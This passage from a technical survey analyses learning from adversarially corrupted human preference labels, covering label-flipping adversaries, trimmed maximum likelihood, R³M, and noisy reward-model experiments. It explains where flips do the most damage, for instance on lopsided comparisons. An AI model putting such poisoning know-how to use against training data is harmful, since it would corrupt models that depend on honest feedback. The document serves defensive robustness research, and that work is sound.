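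The solution is to fit a curve instead of a line. In *SquareχPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this for language models by minimising the squared difference between each label and the model's predicted probability for it. They assume that each label follows Huber's original mixture. The corruption term in their suboptimality gap is of order √ε, as it is for R-LSVI under partial coverage, so the lack of a numerical target is not a serious obstacle in itself.

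Binary labels have one advantage over scalar rewards, because a false label can only be a 0 in place of a 1 or the reverse. In logistic regression, its contribution to the gradient is never larger than the length of x. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) considers an adversary that inspects the data and falsifies labels but not trajectories. It proves its bounds for ordinary maximum likelihood, which discards no records.

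The measure of corruption also needs a new definition. Nika and colleagues point out that the measure Ye and colleagues use, which is based on the Bellman operator, is not well defined for preference data. One alternative is to count false labels. Another is to measure corruption in units of reward, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024), where the annotator prefers τ₁ to τ₀ with probability

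σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀) + δ),

and the shift δ is zero for most pairs.

A bound on the total shift implies a bound on the expected number of false labels, but the reverse does not hold. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so a shift of δ changes the probability of a label by at most |δ|/4. Shifts whose absolute values add up to 400 therefore change at most 100 labels on average, and a theorem about false labels can cover them. No finite shift makes an annotator certain to choose the worse trajectory, so a theorem that bounds the total shift does not cover an adversary that overwrites labels.

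### How the logistic link magnifies errors

To infer a reward difference x from the share p of annotators who prefer the better trajectory, one inverts the logistic function:

x = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

The slope of this inverse is 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ. A small error in p is multiplied by this slope to give the error in x. The slope is 4 when the trajectories are equally good, 9.5 at a difference of 2, and 56.6 at a difference of 4.

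Suppose many annotators compare two trajectories whose true rewards differ by 2. With honest labels, 88.1 per cent favour the better one. An adversary flips 5 per cent of all the labels, choosing only labels that favour the better trajectory, which leaves 83.1 per cent. The inferred difference is now ln(0.831/0.169) = 1.59, a fall of 0.41. A linear estimate using the slope of the log-odds at p = 0.881, about 9.5, gives a fall of 0.05 × 9.5 = 0.48. This is slightly too large because the slope decreases as p approaches one half.

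The table repeats this calculation for other true differences. The last column shows the effect on scalar feedback if the same adversary reversed the sign of 5 per cent of the recorded reward differences.

| True difference | Honest share | Share after flips | Inferred difference | Error from labels | Error from scalars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.1% | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 83.1% | 1.59 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
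| 4 | 98.2% | 93.2% | 2.62 | 1.38 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 2.89 | 3.11 | 0.6 |

After these flips, the inferred difference cannot exceed ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, however large the true difference is. Flips can also make the inferred difference too large, and this error can be worse. At a true difference of 4, only 1.8 per cent of uncorrupted labels favour the worse trajectory. If an adversary flips all of these labels, the inferred difference becomes infinite unless the learner assumes a bound on rewards.

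The bounds of Zhou, Wu and Orabona contain the same slope, γ, evaluated at the largest possible reward difference B, where 1/γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B). Under uniform coverage, their corruption term is of order ε/(γξ). They note that nearly all RLHF bounds, including those for clean data, contain a factor exponential in B. They also report that an early version of Mandal and colleagues' paper lacked this factor because of an error in the proof. The bound in the July 2026 version has an exponential factor.

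If trajectory rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor is about 5 and weakens the bound only a little. If an episode has 20 steps with a reward of up to 1 each, B can be 20. The factor is then about 485 million, which makes the bound useless for any realistic ε.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona attribute the factor to the shape of the logistic function but give no lower bound that contains it. An example shows that the factor is not just a weakness of the proofs. Suppose an express delivery is worth 4, a standard delivery 1.65 and a failed delivery 0. The express route succeeds half the time, so it is worth 2 on average. The standard route always succeeds, so it is worth 1.65, which is 0.35 less. Annotators have compared both express and standard deliveries with failed ones, but never with each other.

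An adversary that flips 5 per cent of the labels in the first group makes an express delivery appear to be worth 2.62, and the express route 1.31. The learner cannot rule out that the labels are uncorrupted, in which case the standard route is better by 0.34. Since it cannot tell whether the labels are corrupted, either route loses about a third of a point in one of the two cases. With scalar feedback, an adversary that set 5 per cent of the express rewards to zero would lower their average only from 4 to 3.8. The express route would still appear to be worth 1.9, and the learner would correctly choose it.

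This loss depends on which pairs the annotators compare. If they had also compared express deliveries with standard ones, the adversary would have had to flip about 19 per cent of those labels to support the false value of 2.62. Comparisons between trajectories of similar quality are therefore much harder to exploit than those in which one trajectory is clearly better.

### Comparisons determine only reward differences

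Adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory does not change any preference probability. It also does not change which policy is best, because every policy's expected reward rises by 10. But the learner cannot detect such a shift from preferences, which affects how much data it needs and how it can be pessimistic.

Suppose the robot's dataset has 1,000 pairs of trips. In 500 pairs both trips went by road, and in the other 500 both went through the park. If the dataset recorded a reward for each trip, it would be excellent for comparing the routes, since half the trips used each one. But preference labels on these pairs contain no information on whether the road is better than the park, because no annotator compared them. Even if ten of the pairs did compare the two routes, an adversary allowed to corrupt 1 per cent of the data could falsify all ten.

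Nika and colleagues therefore require two kinds of coverage. The data must cover the features at each step well, as in standard reinforcement learning, so that the learner can estimate transitions. The data must also cover the differences between the features of paired trajectories well, so that the learner can estimate rewards. Mandal and colleagues also impose two conditions, one on feature differences and one on feature sums.

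Uniform coverage of feature differences, taken literally, is impossible in a linear MDP. The probabilities of all next states add up to 1, so summing μ(s′) over next states gives a vector w with φ(s, a) · w = 1 for every state–action pair. Every trajectory has the same number of steps, so the components along w cancel in every difference, and the smallest eigenvalue of the difference matrix is zero. This direction corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward, so the learner does not need to estimate it. We can therefore fix the constant and require coverage only in the remaining directions. Zhou, Wu and Orabona fix it by requiring the reward coefficients to add up to zero, which is the right choice for tabular features.

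The constant also interferes with pessimism. A pessimistic learner considers every reward function that fits the comparisons and evaluates each policy under the least favourable one. If the constant is free, this worst case depends mostly on the constant rather than the evidence. Mandal and colleagues, like Zhou, Wu and Orabona, subtract the value of a reference policy to cancel the constant. The learner then needs data on how the comparison policy differs from the reference.

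Without a suitable reference policy, more data may not help. Zhou, Wu and Orabona show that the error in the reward coefficients can shrink like 1/√n while the factor that multiplies it in the bound grows like √n. A natural way to avoid this is to use the policy that produced one trajectory of each pair as the reference, as Mandal and colleagues suggest when they define partial coverage. The need for a reference is manageable, but poor coverage of feature differences is a serious restriction because no algorithm can recover the missing comparisons.

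### One label for a whole trajectory

A dataset of 10,000 pairs of five-step trips contains 100,000 state–action records but only 10,000 labels. Each label depends on the total reward of each trip in the pair, so the learner has to work out which steps were responsible. Mandal and colleagues do this by joining the features of all the steps in a trip into one vector. With ten features and five steps, the learner estimates 50 reward coefficients together, whereas value iteration with scalar rewards solves five separate regressions with ten coefficients each.

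A false label can therefore distort the estimated rewards of all ten steps in the pair, while a false scalar reward applies to only one step. However, an adversary that rewrites a fraction ε of the pairs still rewrites at most a fraction ε of the trajectories.

Part of this difficulty exists even without an adversary. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) gives a regret lower bound of order (d_P + d_T)√K over K episodes for a learner that receives clean feedback once per episode. Here d_P is the dimension of the transition model, and d_T is the dimension of the model for trajectory feedback. The proof of the d_T term treats each trajectory as one arm of a linear bandit.

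All of this assumes that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. If annotators judge the trajectory as a whole, the best action may depend on everything earlier in the episode. Mandal and colleagues point out that even computing the best policy is then hard, so no robust oracle for ordinary MDPs would be enough.

### From a few false labels to an error in every reward

The obvious way to use R-LSVI is to estimate the reward coefficients from the comparisons, label every transition with its estimated reward, and pass the result to the algorithm. Let θ⋆ be the true coefficients and θ̂ the estimate. The reward attached to a transition is then wrong by

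φ(s, a) · (θ̂ − θ⋆).

In general this is nonzero for almost every transition, even if the adversary flipped only a few labels.

For example, suppose an adversary flips 100 of the 10,000 preference labels, and the fitted rewards are each wrong by 0.01 as a result. Only 1 per cent of the preference labels are corrupted, but every reward in the relabelled data differs from the true reward, so the corrupted fraction is 100 per cent and a theorem for ε-corruption guarantees nothing. Sampling noise has the same effect, since an estimate from finitely many uncorrupted labels is never exact.

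However, the oracle's guarantee does not require the true rewards. No matter how inaccurate θ̂ is, the guarantee holds in a second MDP with the same transitions as the true one but with rewards φ(s, a) · θ̂. The estimated rewards are correct in this MDP by definition, so the only false records are those in which the adversary changed the trajectory. These make up at most about a fraction ε of the data, and there are none if the adversary changed only labels.

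It remains to transfer the guarantee to the true MDP. Write V(π, θ) for the value of policy π when the reward coefficients are θ. Let π⋆ be the best policy under the true rewards and π̂ the policy that the oracle returns. The suboptimality gap is the sum of three differences:

- the error in the value of the best policy: V(π⋆, θ⋆) − V(π⋆, θ̂)
- the oracle's loss under the estimated rewards: V(π⋆, θ̂) − V(π̂, θ̂)
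- the error in the value of the returned policy: V(π̂, θ̂) − V(π̂, θ⋆)

The oracle's guarantee bounds the middle difference by some f(ε). The other two depend only on the reward estimate. Each is at most the sum of the reward errors along one policy's path, so together they are at most 2√H · ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖. Mandal and colleagues prove a theorem of this form, with the larger factor 2√(Hd) in place of 2√H. If each reward is wrong by at most 0.01 and an episode has five steps, the two differences add at most 0.1 to the gap.

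The argument requires the reward estimate to be independent of the data the oracle receives. Otherwise, the adversary's changes and the errors in θ̂ could be related in a way the oracle's proof does not allow. Mandal and colleagues split the dataset at random and use separate parts to estimate rewards and to learn the policy.

Because sparse label errors become dense reward errors, the scalar theorem can be applied only indirectly. All the difficulty is then in bounding ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖, and this bound again contains the factors for the logistic link and for the coverage of feature differences.

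### Using a summed budget instead

CR-PEVI has a guarantee in terms of the total size C of the corruption, so it can also cover small errors in every record. Once each transition has an estimated reward, corruption measured through the Bellman operator is defined again. With n trajectories of H steps and an error of u in each reward, C is nHu. Under uniform coverage, the corruption term of CR-PEVI is of order dC/n, which gives

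dHu.

Treating the reward error separately gives a term of at most 2Hu. The budget theorem also covers the dense error, but its term is larger by a factor of order d. With ten features (d = 10), five steps (H = 5) and u = 0.01, the budget theorem's term is about 0.5, ignoring its constant, and the separate term is about 0.1.

The extra factor arises because the budget theorem allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors, in which an adversary could concentrate all of C on one poorly covered direction. The errors here are much more structured, because the estimated reward is linear in the features and the relabelled data describe a valid linear MDP. The online method of He et al. has a similar weakness when every reward is off by the same small amount.

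CR-PEVI must also know C to set its weights. To supply it, the learner needs a bound on the reward error, which the separate treatment also requires. Ye and colleagues' suggestion for an unknown budget does not solve this, because it tolerates C only up to about √n. Even with honest labels, the typical error of a reward estimated from n comparisons is at least of order √(d/n). For n = 10,000 and d = 10, that is about 0.03, which gives a C of about 1,600 over five steps. Estimation error alone would therefore exceed the tolerated budget of about 100, without any adversarial corruption.

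If the learner knows C, this sampling error has little effect. Substituting √(d/n) for u gives Hd^(3/2)/√n, which is no larger in order than the error CR-PEVI already has on clean data.

Mandal and colleagues mention Ye and colleagues' work on CR-PEVI as a possible way to extend their own method to general function classes. CR-PEVI relies on genuine records of states and actions, so combining the two methods is safest when only the labels can be false.

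### Lower bounds for corrupted preferences

When feedback is fully adversarial, learning from comparisons provably leads to higher regret than learning from scalar rewards. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) lets an adversary choose new preference probabilities for K items in every round. It measures regret against the Borda winner, the item with the highest average chance of beating the others. Regret over T rounds is at least of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), and one of the paper's algorithms achieves this up to logarithmic factors. With scalar rewards, Exp3 achieves order √T. Ignoring the number of items, these rates give 10,000 for comparisons and 1,000 for scalar rewards over a million rounds. But the adversary in this result has no limit on its corruption, so the result does not show that a bounded amount of corruption harms learning from preferences more than learning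 from scalar rewards.

For bounded corruption online, the known lower bounds have the same form as for scalar rewards. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study a learner that compares two actions in each round, with a continuous set of actions and a strongly concave utility function. The adversary shifts the difference in utility by an amount that must shrink over time, at most of order t^(ρ−1) in round t, so the total over T rounds is of order T^ρ. They prove that regret can be as high as order

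d · max(√T, T^ρ),

even if the learner knows ρ. For ρ = 0.75 and a million rounds, T^ρ is about 32,000, although the shift in the last round is only about 0.03. Small errors spread over all rounds can thus do damage proportional to their total.

Their proof starts from a lower bound for scalar rewards and converts it to comparisons through a linear link, σ(x) = (1 + x)/2, so it cannot show whether the logistic function makes the problem harder. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier lower bounds for flipped labels have the same order. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) gives an algorithm for up to C false labels and a lower bound that the algorithm matches.

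In the offline setting, Zhou, Wu and Orabona argue that learning from preferences in a linear bandit is at least as hard as learning from rewards, up to a factor of two in the number of samples. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound, of order dε in a bandit, then applies to preferences too, since its proof needs only false rewards. With the best possible uniform coverage, ξ = 1/d, the upper bound of Zhou, Wu and Orabona is dε/γ, which is larger by the factor 1/γ from the logistic link. The express-delivery example shows that an adversary can exploit this factor when annotators make only lopsided comparisons, but it does not determine the best rate for datasets that also contain close comparisons.

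With partial coverage, their upper bound grows like √ε while the lower bound is linear in ε. Zhang and colleagues' results for scalar rewards have the same gap, so the gap is not evidence that preferences are harder to learn from. *SquareχPO* also has a √ε term, which Zhou and colleagues believe can become linear under Huber's weaker model of corruption.

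## Estimating a reward from corrupted comparisons

A scalar-reward guarantee is useful for preference data only if the estimated reward coefficients θ̂ are close to the true ones, θ⋆. A few false labels on clear-cut pairs can move an ordinary estimate a long way. The most direct remedy is to fit the reward only to the comparisons it explains best.

### The logistic likelihood and its trimmed version

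Let x_n be the difference between the features of the two trajectories in record n, φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₀). Let the label o_n be +1 if the annotator preferred τ₁ and −1 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the label is

P_θ(o_n | x_n) = σ(o_n θ · x_n),

and maximum likelihood picks the θ that maximises the sum of log P_θ(o_n | x_n) over all records. The sum is concave in θ, so standard methods find its maximum. Its gradient is

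Σ (1 − P_θ(o_n | x_n)) · o_n x_n.

Each record therefore pulls θ towards its own label. The less probable the label looks, the harder it pulls, so false labels on obvious comparisons pull hardest.

Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, analysed an old heuristic for this problem. The trimmed estimate is

θ̂ = argmax over θ of the largest value, over all subsets S of (1 − ε)N records, of Σ_{n∈S} log P_θ(o_n | x_n).

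Trying every subset is hopeless. There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to leave out 100 records from 10,000. But the problem is easy if either S or θ is fixed, so one can alternate between them. In the form that Mandal and colleagues use, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with θ = 0.
2. Keep the (1 − ε)N records whose labels are most probable under the current θ.
3. Refit θ to those records by maximum likelihood, subject to a limit on its length.
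4. Go back to item 2, and stop when the log-likelihood improves by less than a small threshold.

The limit on the length of θ matters because trimming can leave a set of comparisons in which every label favours the better trajectory. The likelihood then keeps rising as θ grows.

### Ten comparisons with one flipped label

Suppose each robot trip has a single feature, the true coefficient is θ⋆ = 1, and the learner has ten comparisons.

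| Feature difference | Labels for the better trip | Labels for the worse trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 (flipped) |

The two labels for the worse trip in the first row are uncorrupted. Ordinary maximum likelihood on all ten records gives θ = 0.25. It would have given 1.16 without the flip, so one false label reduced the estimated reward by nearly four fifths.

With ε = 10 per cent, the trimmed version leaves out one record per round. In the first round θ is 0, so every label has probability one half and the choice of which to leave out is arbitrary. If the algorithm leaves out one of the four honest labels for the better trip in the first row, fitting the other nine records gives θ = 0.19.

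In the second round, the flipped label has a probability of 0.32 under this θ, and every other label has at least 0.45. The algorithm leaves out the flipped label, restores the honest one and refits, which gives θ = 1.15. A third round would make the same choice, so the algorithm stops. The first arbitrary choice doesn't matter here, because whichever record the algorithm leaves out first, the fitted θ is positive, which makes the flipped label the least probable.

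Trimming distorts the estimate when no label is corrupted. If the tenth label had been honest and the learner still left out one record, it would discard an honest label for the worse trip and estimate θ = 1.67 instead of 1.16. The method also cannot detect a flipped label in the first row, because honest annotators produce such labels too. Such a flip does less harm, because its pull on θ is at most 1, compared with up to 4 for a flip in the last row.

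### Why false features are harder than false labels

The proof by Awasthi and colleagues starts from the fact that if k false records remain after trimming, at least k uncorrupted records must have been removed. The records kept are at least as probable under θ̂ as the uncorrupted ones removed, or the algorithm would have swapped them. A false label that remains therefore cannot be very improbable under θ̂, which limits 1 − P, the first factor in its pull.

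The second factor is the feature difference x_n. If the adversary can change only labels, the x_n are uncorrupted, and in well-behaved data no small group of them has extreme values in the same direction. Statisticians call this property resilience. It limits the combined influence of the survivors, so any point where the algorithm stops must be close to the true θ⋆, even if that point is not optimal.

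When N is at least of order d/ε², the error for logistic regression is of order ε log(1/ε), an expression that equals 0.046 at ε = 1 per cent. No method can do better than order ε, so later work could improve this rate by at most the logarithmic factor. The result assumes that the features have light (sub-Gaussian) tails and treats the length of θ⋆ as a constant.

The second half of the argument fails when features are false. Suppose the adversary also changes the last record's feature difference in the toy data from 4 to 40. Unless the first arbitrary choice removes this record, it outweighs all the others combined, and the first fit gives a slightly negative θ. Under a negative θ, the false record is the most probable of the ten, so the algorithm keeps it, discards an honest comparison, and settles at a θ of about −0.06. The learned reward then favours the worse trip. Leaving out the false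 record would have given a higher likelihood, but the alternating search does not reach that solution.

A learner that knows the maximum length of x can reject a value of 40. This check is too weak when there are many features, because a difference of length 1 may be normal in one direction but ten times the typical size in another. Several fake records can also all point the same way while each looks normal on its own.

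Awasthi and colleagues deal with this by preprocessing, but their method needs to know the covariance matrix of the honest features. In the version of their paper dated July 2026, Mandal and colleagues estimate it from the corrupted data:

1. Split the records at random into three parts, and use the first to compute a robust estimate Σ̂ of the average of x xᵀ.
2. Whiten the second part by replacing each x with z = Σ̂^(−1/2) x. Honest records then have about the same spread in every direction.
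3. Filter the whitened records. Filtering looks for directions in which the data vary more than honest data could, and removes records that are extreme along them.
4. Run the trimmed fit on what remains, converting each z back to Σ̂^(1/2) z inside the likelihood so that θ keeps its original meaning.

The third part is reserved for learning the policy. After filtering, no remaining group of up to an ε fraction of the records can distort the mean or variance much in any direction, which restores the resilience the proof needs.

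An ordinary covariance estimate would be less accurate in the first step than the robust one. As in R-LSVI, false records can change the ordinary estimate by up to ε in any direction. Where coverage is poorest, this is a relative error of ε/ξ, or 20 per cent at ε = 1 per cent and ξ = 0.05. The robust estimator has a relative error of order ε log(1/ε), about 5 per cent at the same ε. However, it needs a number of samples polynomial in pᵗ, where p is the number of coefficients and t is about log(1/ε). For 50 coefficients and ε = 1 per cent, pᵗ is about 67 million. The sample size in the main theorem of Mandal and colleagues does not include this requirement. Ignoring constants, that sample size is about 1.5 million for five steps and ten features per step.

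The May 2025 proceedings version of the paper, by Mandal and colleagues, has the same abstract as the July 2026 version and already claims robustness to manipulated trajectory features. In the 2026 version, that claim rests on the four steps above. The 2026 bound also includes the exponential factor that an early version lacked, so the numerical guarantee should come from the 2026 version.

### The parameter-error bound

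Let L be the maximum length of x. Uniform coverage here means that the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of x is at least ξL, and the theorem needs ξ ≥ 5ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, Mandal and colleagues then bound the error by

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖ ≤ C₁ · (ε/ξ) · exp( 2L + √(log(1/(2δε))) ),

where C₁ is an unspecified constant. They summarise the dependence on ε as ε^(1−o(1)), because exp(√(log(1/ε))) grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε. It is still large at realistic values. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 1/(2δε) is 1,000, its logarithm is 6.9, and the square root of that is 2.63. The exponential of 2.63 is about 14, so this term turns an ε of 0.01 into 0.14. That is worse than √ε, which is 0.1. The bound's dependence on ε beats a square root only when ε is below about 0.4 per cent.

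Two more factors are exp(2L) and 1/ξ. In the easiest case, a one-step problem with ten features, L = 1, and the best possible coverage (ξ = 0.1), exp(2L) is about 7.4 and 1/ξ is 10.

| Corrupted fraction ε | exp(√(log(1/(2δε)))) | Bound on the error, with C₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 21 | 1.5 |
| 0.01% | 30 | 0.22 |

The coefficient vectors in this problem have length at most √10, so any two are at most about 6.3 apart. At ε = 1 per cent the bound is at least this large, so it does not rule out any coefficient vector.

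Two details of the proof make the guarantee somewhat weaker than stated. The last line of the proof adds 3/ξ to the factor of 14, but the stated bound omits this term. At ξ = 0.1 the term is 30, which would more than triple the first entry in the table. It also makes the error scale with 1/ξ² when coverage is poor. The proof also assumes that |θ · x| is at most L, although the algorithm allows θ a length of √(Hd), so the exponential factor would have to be larger than stated for long episodes.

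If the adversary changes only labels, Zhou, Wu and Orabona's bound for ordinary maximum likelihood is better because it is linear in ε without the factor of 14.

### A confidence set in place of a single estimate

Under partial coverage, no estimator is guaranteed to have a small error ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖, because the data contain no comparisons along some directions, or so few that the adversary can corrupt them all.

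It is still possible to say how well the true θ⋆ must explain the data. Mandal and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average log-likelihood of θ⋆ falls short of that of θ̂ by at most about

ζ = 6εH√d + 2(d/N) · log(HN/δ).

The first term accounts for corruption. A trajectory's features have length at most √H and θ has length at most √(Hd), so a false record can change the log-likelihood by at most a constant multiple of H√d, and at most a fraction ε of the records are false. The second term accounts for sampling noise and shrinks as N grows.

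The learner keeps every θ whose average log-likelihood is within ζ of θ̂'s. These θ form a confidence set that is narrow in directions with plenty of data and extends to the permitted limits in directions with none. The set is convex because the log-likelihood is concave. The policy-learning stage relies on this convexity when it searches the set for the least favourable reward.

The same inequality holds with the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate in place of θ̂, so trimming is not essential here. The set is robust because ζ includes an allowance for corruption.

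That allowance is large. With five steps, ten features per step and ε = 1 per cent, 6εH√d is 0.95. Setting θ = 0, which makes all trajectories equally good, gives an average log-likelihood of −0.69. No θ can score above zero, so none can beat θ = 0 by more than 0.69, which is less than the allowance. θ = 0 is therefore always in the set, and the learner cannot rule out that all trajectories are equally good. Even with unlimited data, the set can exclude θ = 0 only if ε is below about 0.7 per cent.

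### R³M: false labels as sparse outliers

Trimming makes a yes-or-no decision about each record. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin and colleagues instead give each record its own correction δ_i and estimate all the corrections together with the reward. For a pair in which the annotator preferred trajectory w to trajectory l, their method, R³M, minimises the sum over records of

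−log σ( r(w) − r(l) + δ_i ) + λ|δ_i|.

The penalty λ|δ_i|, known as an ℓ₁ penalty, sets most of the corrections to exactly zero. Given the current reward, the best correction has a simple formula:

δ_i = max{ log(1/λ − 1) − (r(w) − r(l)), 0 }.

Computing it adds almost no computation to training. It caps each record's weight in the reward estimate at λ, whereas in ordinary maximum likelihood the weight 1 − P can approach 1. This limits a false label's influence but does not eliminate it. For linear rewards the problem is convex, so the optimization cannot get stuck at a poor solution, as the alternating search can.

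The estimate of θ depends heavily on λ. On the ten comparisons above, where the true θ is 1, the estimate is 0.27 at λ = 0.7, 0.54 at λ = 0.5 and 1.32 at λ = 0.2. At λ = 0.2, seven of the ten records receive a positive correction, although only one is false.

The theorem covers a table of states and actions with one-step episodes. It assumes that at most s corrections are nonzero, that none is larger than a constant C, and that the squared rewards add up to at most a constant B. With n comparisons and M state–action pairs, the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences is at most

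(4/γ²) · (4s/n + C₀M/n),  where 1/γ = 2 + exp(√2·B + C) + exp(−√2·B − C)

and C₀ is a constant. On clean data the error is of order M/n, so up to about M false labels do not change the order of the error. The corruption term tends to zero only if s grows more slowly than n. With a fixed share of false labels it stays put, and it is large. For B = 1, C = 0.6 and 1 per cent of false labels, it is about 15, when no estimate that respects the limit on rewards can have a mean squared error above 8.

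The theorem also sets the penalty to λ = 1/n in a problem that averages over records, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. At that value, a positive correction always raises the penalty by more than it improves the log-likelihood, so every δ_i is zero and R³M coincides with ordinary maximum likelihood. The guarantee therefore holds but gives no reason to prefer R³M, so the case for the method has to rest on its experiments.

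In 2024, Bukharin and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots, generating preferences from the true reward and corrupting them in three ways. The harshest corruption flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest reward differences. The table gives the return as a share of what the same training achieved with the true reward, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | Method | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
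|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Standard | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Half-cheetah | R³M | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Ant | Standard | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Ant | R³M | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | Standard | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | R³M | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

R³M scores higher in eight of nine comparisons, but most of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, and both methods fail when a quarter of the labels are flipped. The gains were often larger in another test, where annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model with extra randomness. On the ant task at twice the usual temperature, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.85. Those labels are noisy rather than corrupted, since the extra randomness only shrinks all reward differences by the same factor. The researchers also chose the settings using the policies' returns, which a learner with only corrupted labels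 could not do.

R³M's corrections can also be added to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a test using Llama-2 7B and unaltered human data, Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers to 800 prompts with those of the starting model. R³M won 64.1 per cent of comparisons on dialogue and 62.1 per cent on summarisation, compared with 59.9 and 57.7 per cent for plain DPO. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.7 percentage points. Training once, discarding doubtful pairs and training again did slightly better than R³M on summarisation, at 62.6 per cent, but took twice the computation.

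R³M gave positive corrections to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 per cent of the summarisation labels. Claude 3 agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, so the corrections pick out doubtful comparisons. The percentages don't measure how many labels are false, because they depend on λ and include honest minority opinions.

### Newer work on noisy reward models

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how much random corruption ordinary reward models can tolerate by swapping between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels in a widely used dialogue dataset. Swapping 16 per cent of the labels halved the average reward margin between preferred and rejected answers for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters. Halving the margin for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, took 33 per cent.

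The Bradley–Terry formula accounts for the first figure. With unlimited data, randomly swapping 10.5 per cent of the labels halves an inferred reward difference of 4, and swapping about 20 per cent halves a difference of 2. The share needed rises towards a maximum of 25 per cent as the difference shrinks, so the result for Gemma must also reflect something about the model or its training. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer did not fall in step with the margin, so it is a poor warning sign. With half the labels swapped, the labels contain no information, yet the scores were not random, and their correlation with answer length had risen from 0.16 to 0.39.

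The kind of error matters as well as the amount. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded labels, which record how strongly the annotator prefers an answer. A model trained on clean labels scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Shifting 75 per cent of the labels along the scale lowered the score only to 0.808, while replacing 50 per cent with arbitrary ones lowered it to 0.757. Neither experiment aimed its errors at the comparisons where they would do the most harm, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform under a deliberate attack.

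Several new estimators address the same kind of noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) proposes SelectiveRM and compares it with 14 earlier methods on three datasets with flipped labels. Some of these methods estimate how often labels flip and correct the loss accordingly, which works when flips follow a stable pattern, but an adversary has reason to avoid such a pattern. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the training examples of a reward model. Besides the noisy data, it uses a separate target dataset, whereas trimming needs only a value for ε.

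Noise can also come from honest people who want different things. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models side by side and combines them with weights that depend on the trajectory, so that conflicting preferences are not averaged into one reward. The paper reports better preference prediction and more reliable policies than strong single-model methods achieve on simulated locomotion and manipulation. However, coordinated false labels also form a consistent pattern, and nothing in the basic design distinguishes them from a real minority view.

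Theoretical work has meanwhile moved to settings with several agents. In the model of Nika and colleagues, each pair of trajectories carries one label per agent, and each agent's labels follow a Bradley–Terry model with that agent's own reward. An adversary that controls a fraction ε of the records can falsify every label in them, but this corrupts only a fraction ε of each agent's labels. Trimming can therefore be used to estimate each agent's reward separately, with the same requirement that the data cover all feature differences.

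## Using a robust reinforcement-learning algorithm inside a preference-learning pipeline

After estimating a reward from comparisons, a learner can find a good policy by calling an algorithm designed for scalar rewards. The algorithm's guarantee holds only if its inputs satisfy the conditions of its theorem. This is easy to arrange with uncorrupted comparisons, but corruption causes a loss that depends on how precisely the comparisons determine the reward and how much information the algorithm returns.

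### Approximate rewards from honest comparisons

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) studied an online learner that can act in the environment and have annotators compare trajectories, but never sees a reward. They placed an interface between the annotators and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to supply an approximate reward whenever the algorithm needs one for a trajectory.

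The interface first runs a random policy once to get a reference trajectory τ₀. It also keeps a set of plausible reward functions, which at the start contains every function the learner considers possible. Suppose the algorithm can tolerate an error of u in each reward. For a new trajectory τ, the interface does the following:

1. If all plausible reward functions agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within u, it returns the difference given by any one of them, without consulting an annotator.
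2. Otherwise, annotators compare τ with τ₀ many times. The interface takes the share who prefer τ and inverts the link function, which turns reward differences into preference probabilities, to get an estimated difference.
3. It removes every reward function whose squared errors on the estimates so far add up to more than u²/16, and returns the new estimate.

All returned rewards are relative to τ₀, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. The algorithm needs exactly as many episodes as it would with true rewards. The number of comparisons is at most of order

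d² / (γ²u²),

where d is the eluder dimension of the reward functions and γ is the smallest slope of the link function. This number depends on how hard the reward is to learn, but not on how hard the environment is to explore. Learning a complete reward function beforehand would require data from everywhere, which is an exploration problem in its own right. The interface only needs comparisons for trajectories that the algorithm actually reaches.

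The tolerance u requires almost nothing extra of the algorithm. In the tabular setting, an error of u at each of H steps changes the value of any policy by at most Hu, so every tabular algorithm with a target gap of g can tolerate a u of about g/H. For the delivery robot, with five state–action pairs, two steps and a target gap of 0.1, one of Wang and colleagues' examples gives about 4,000 episodes and 260,000 single-step comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

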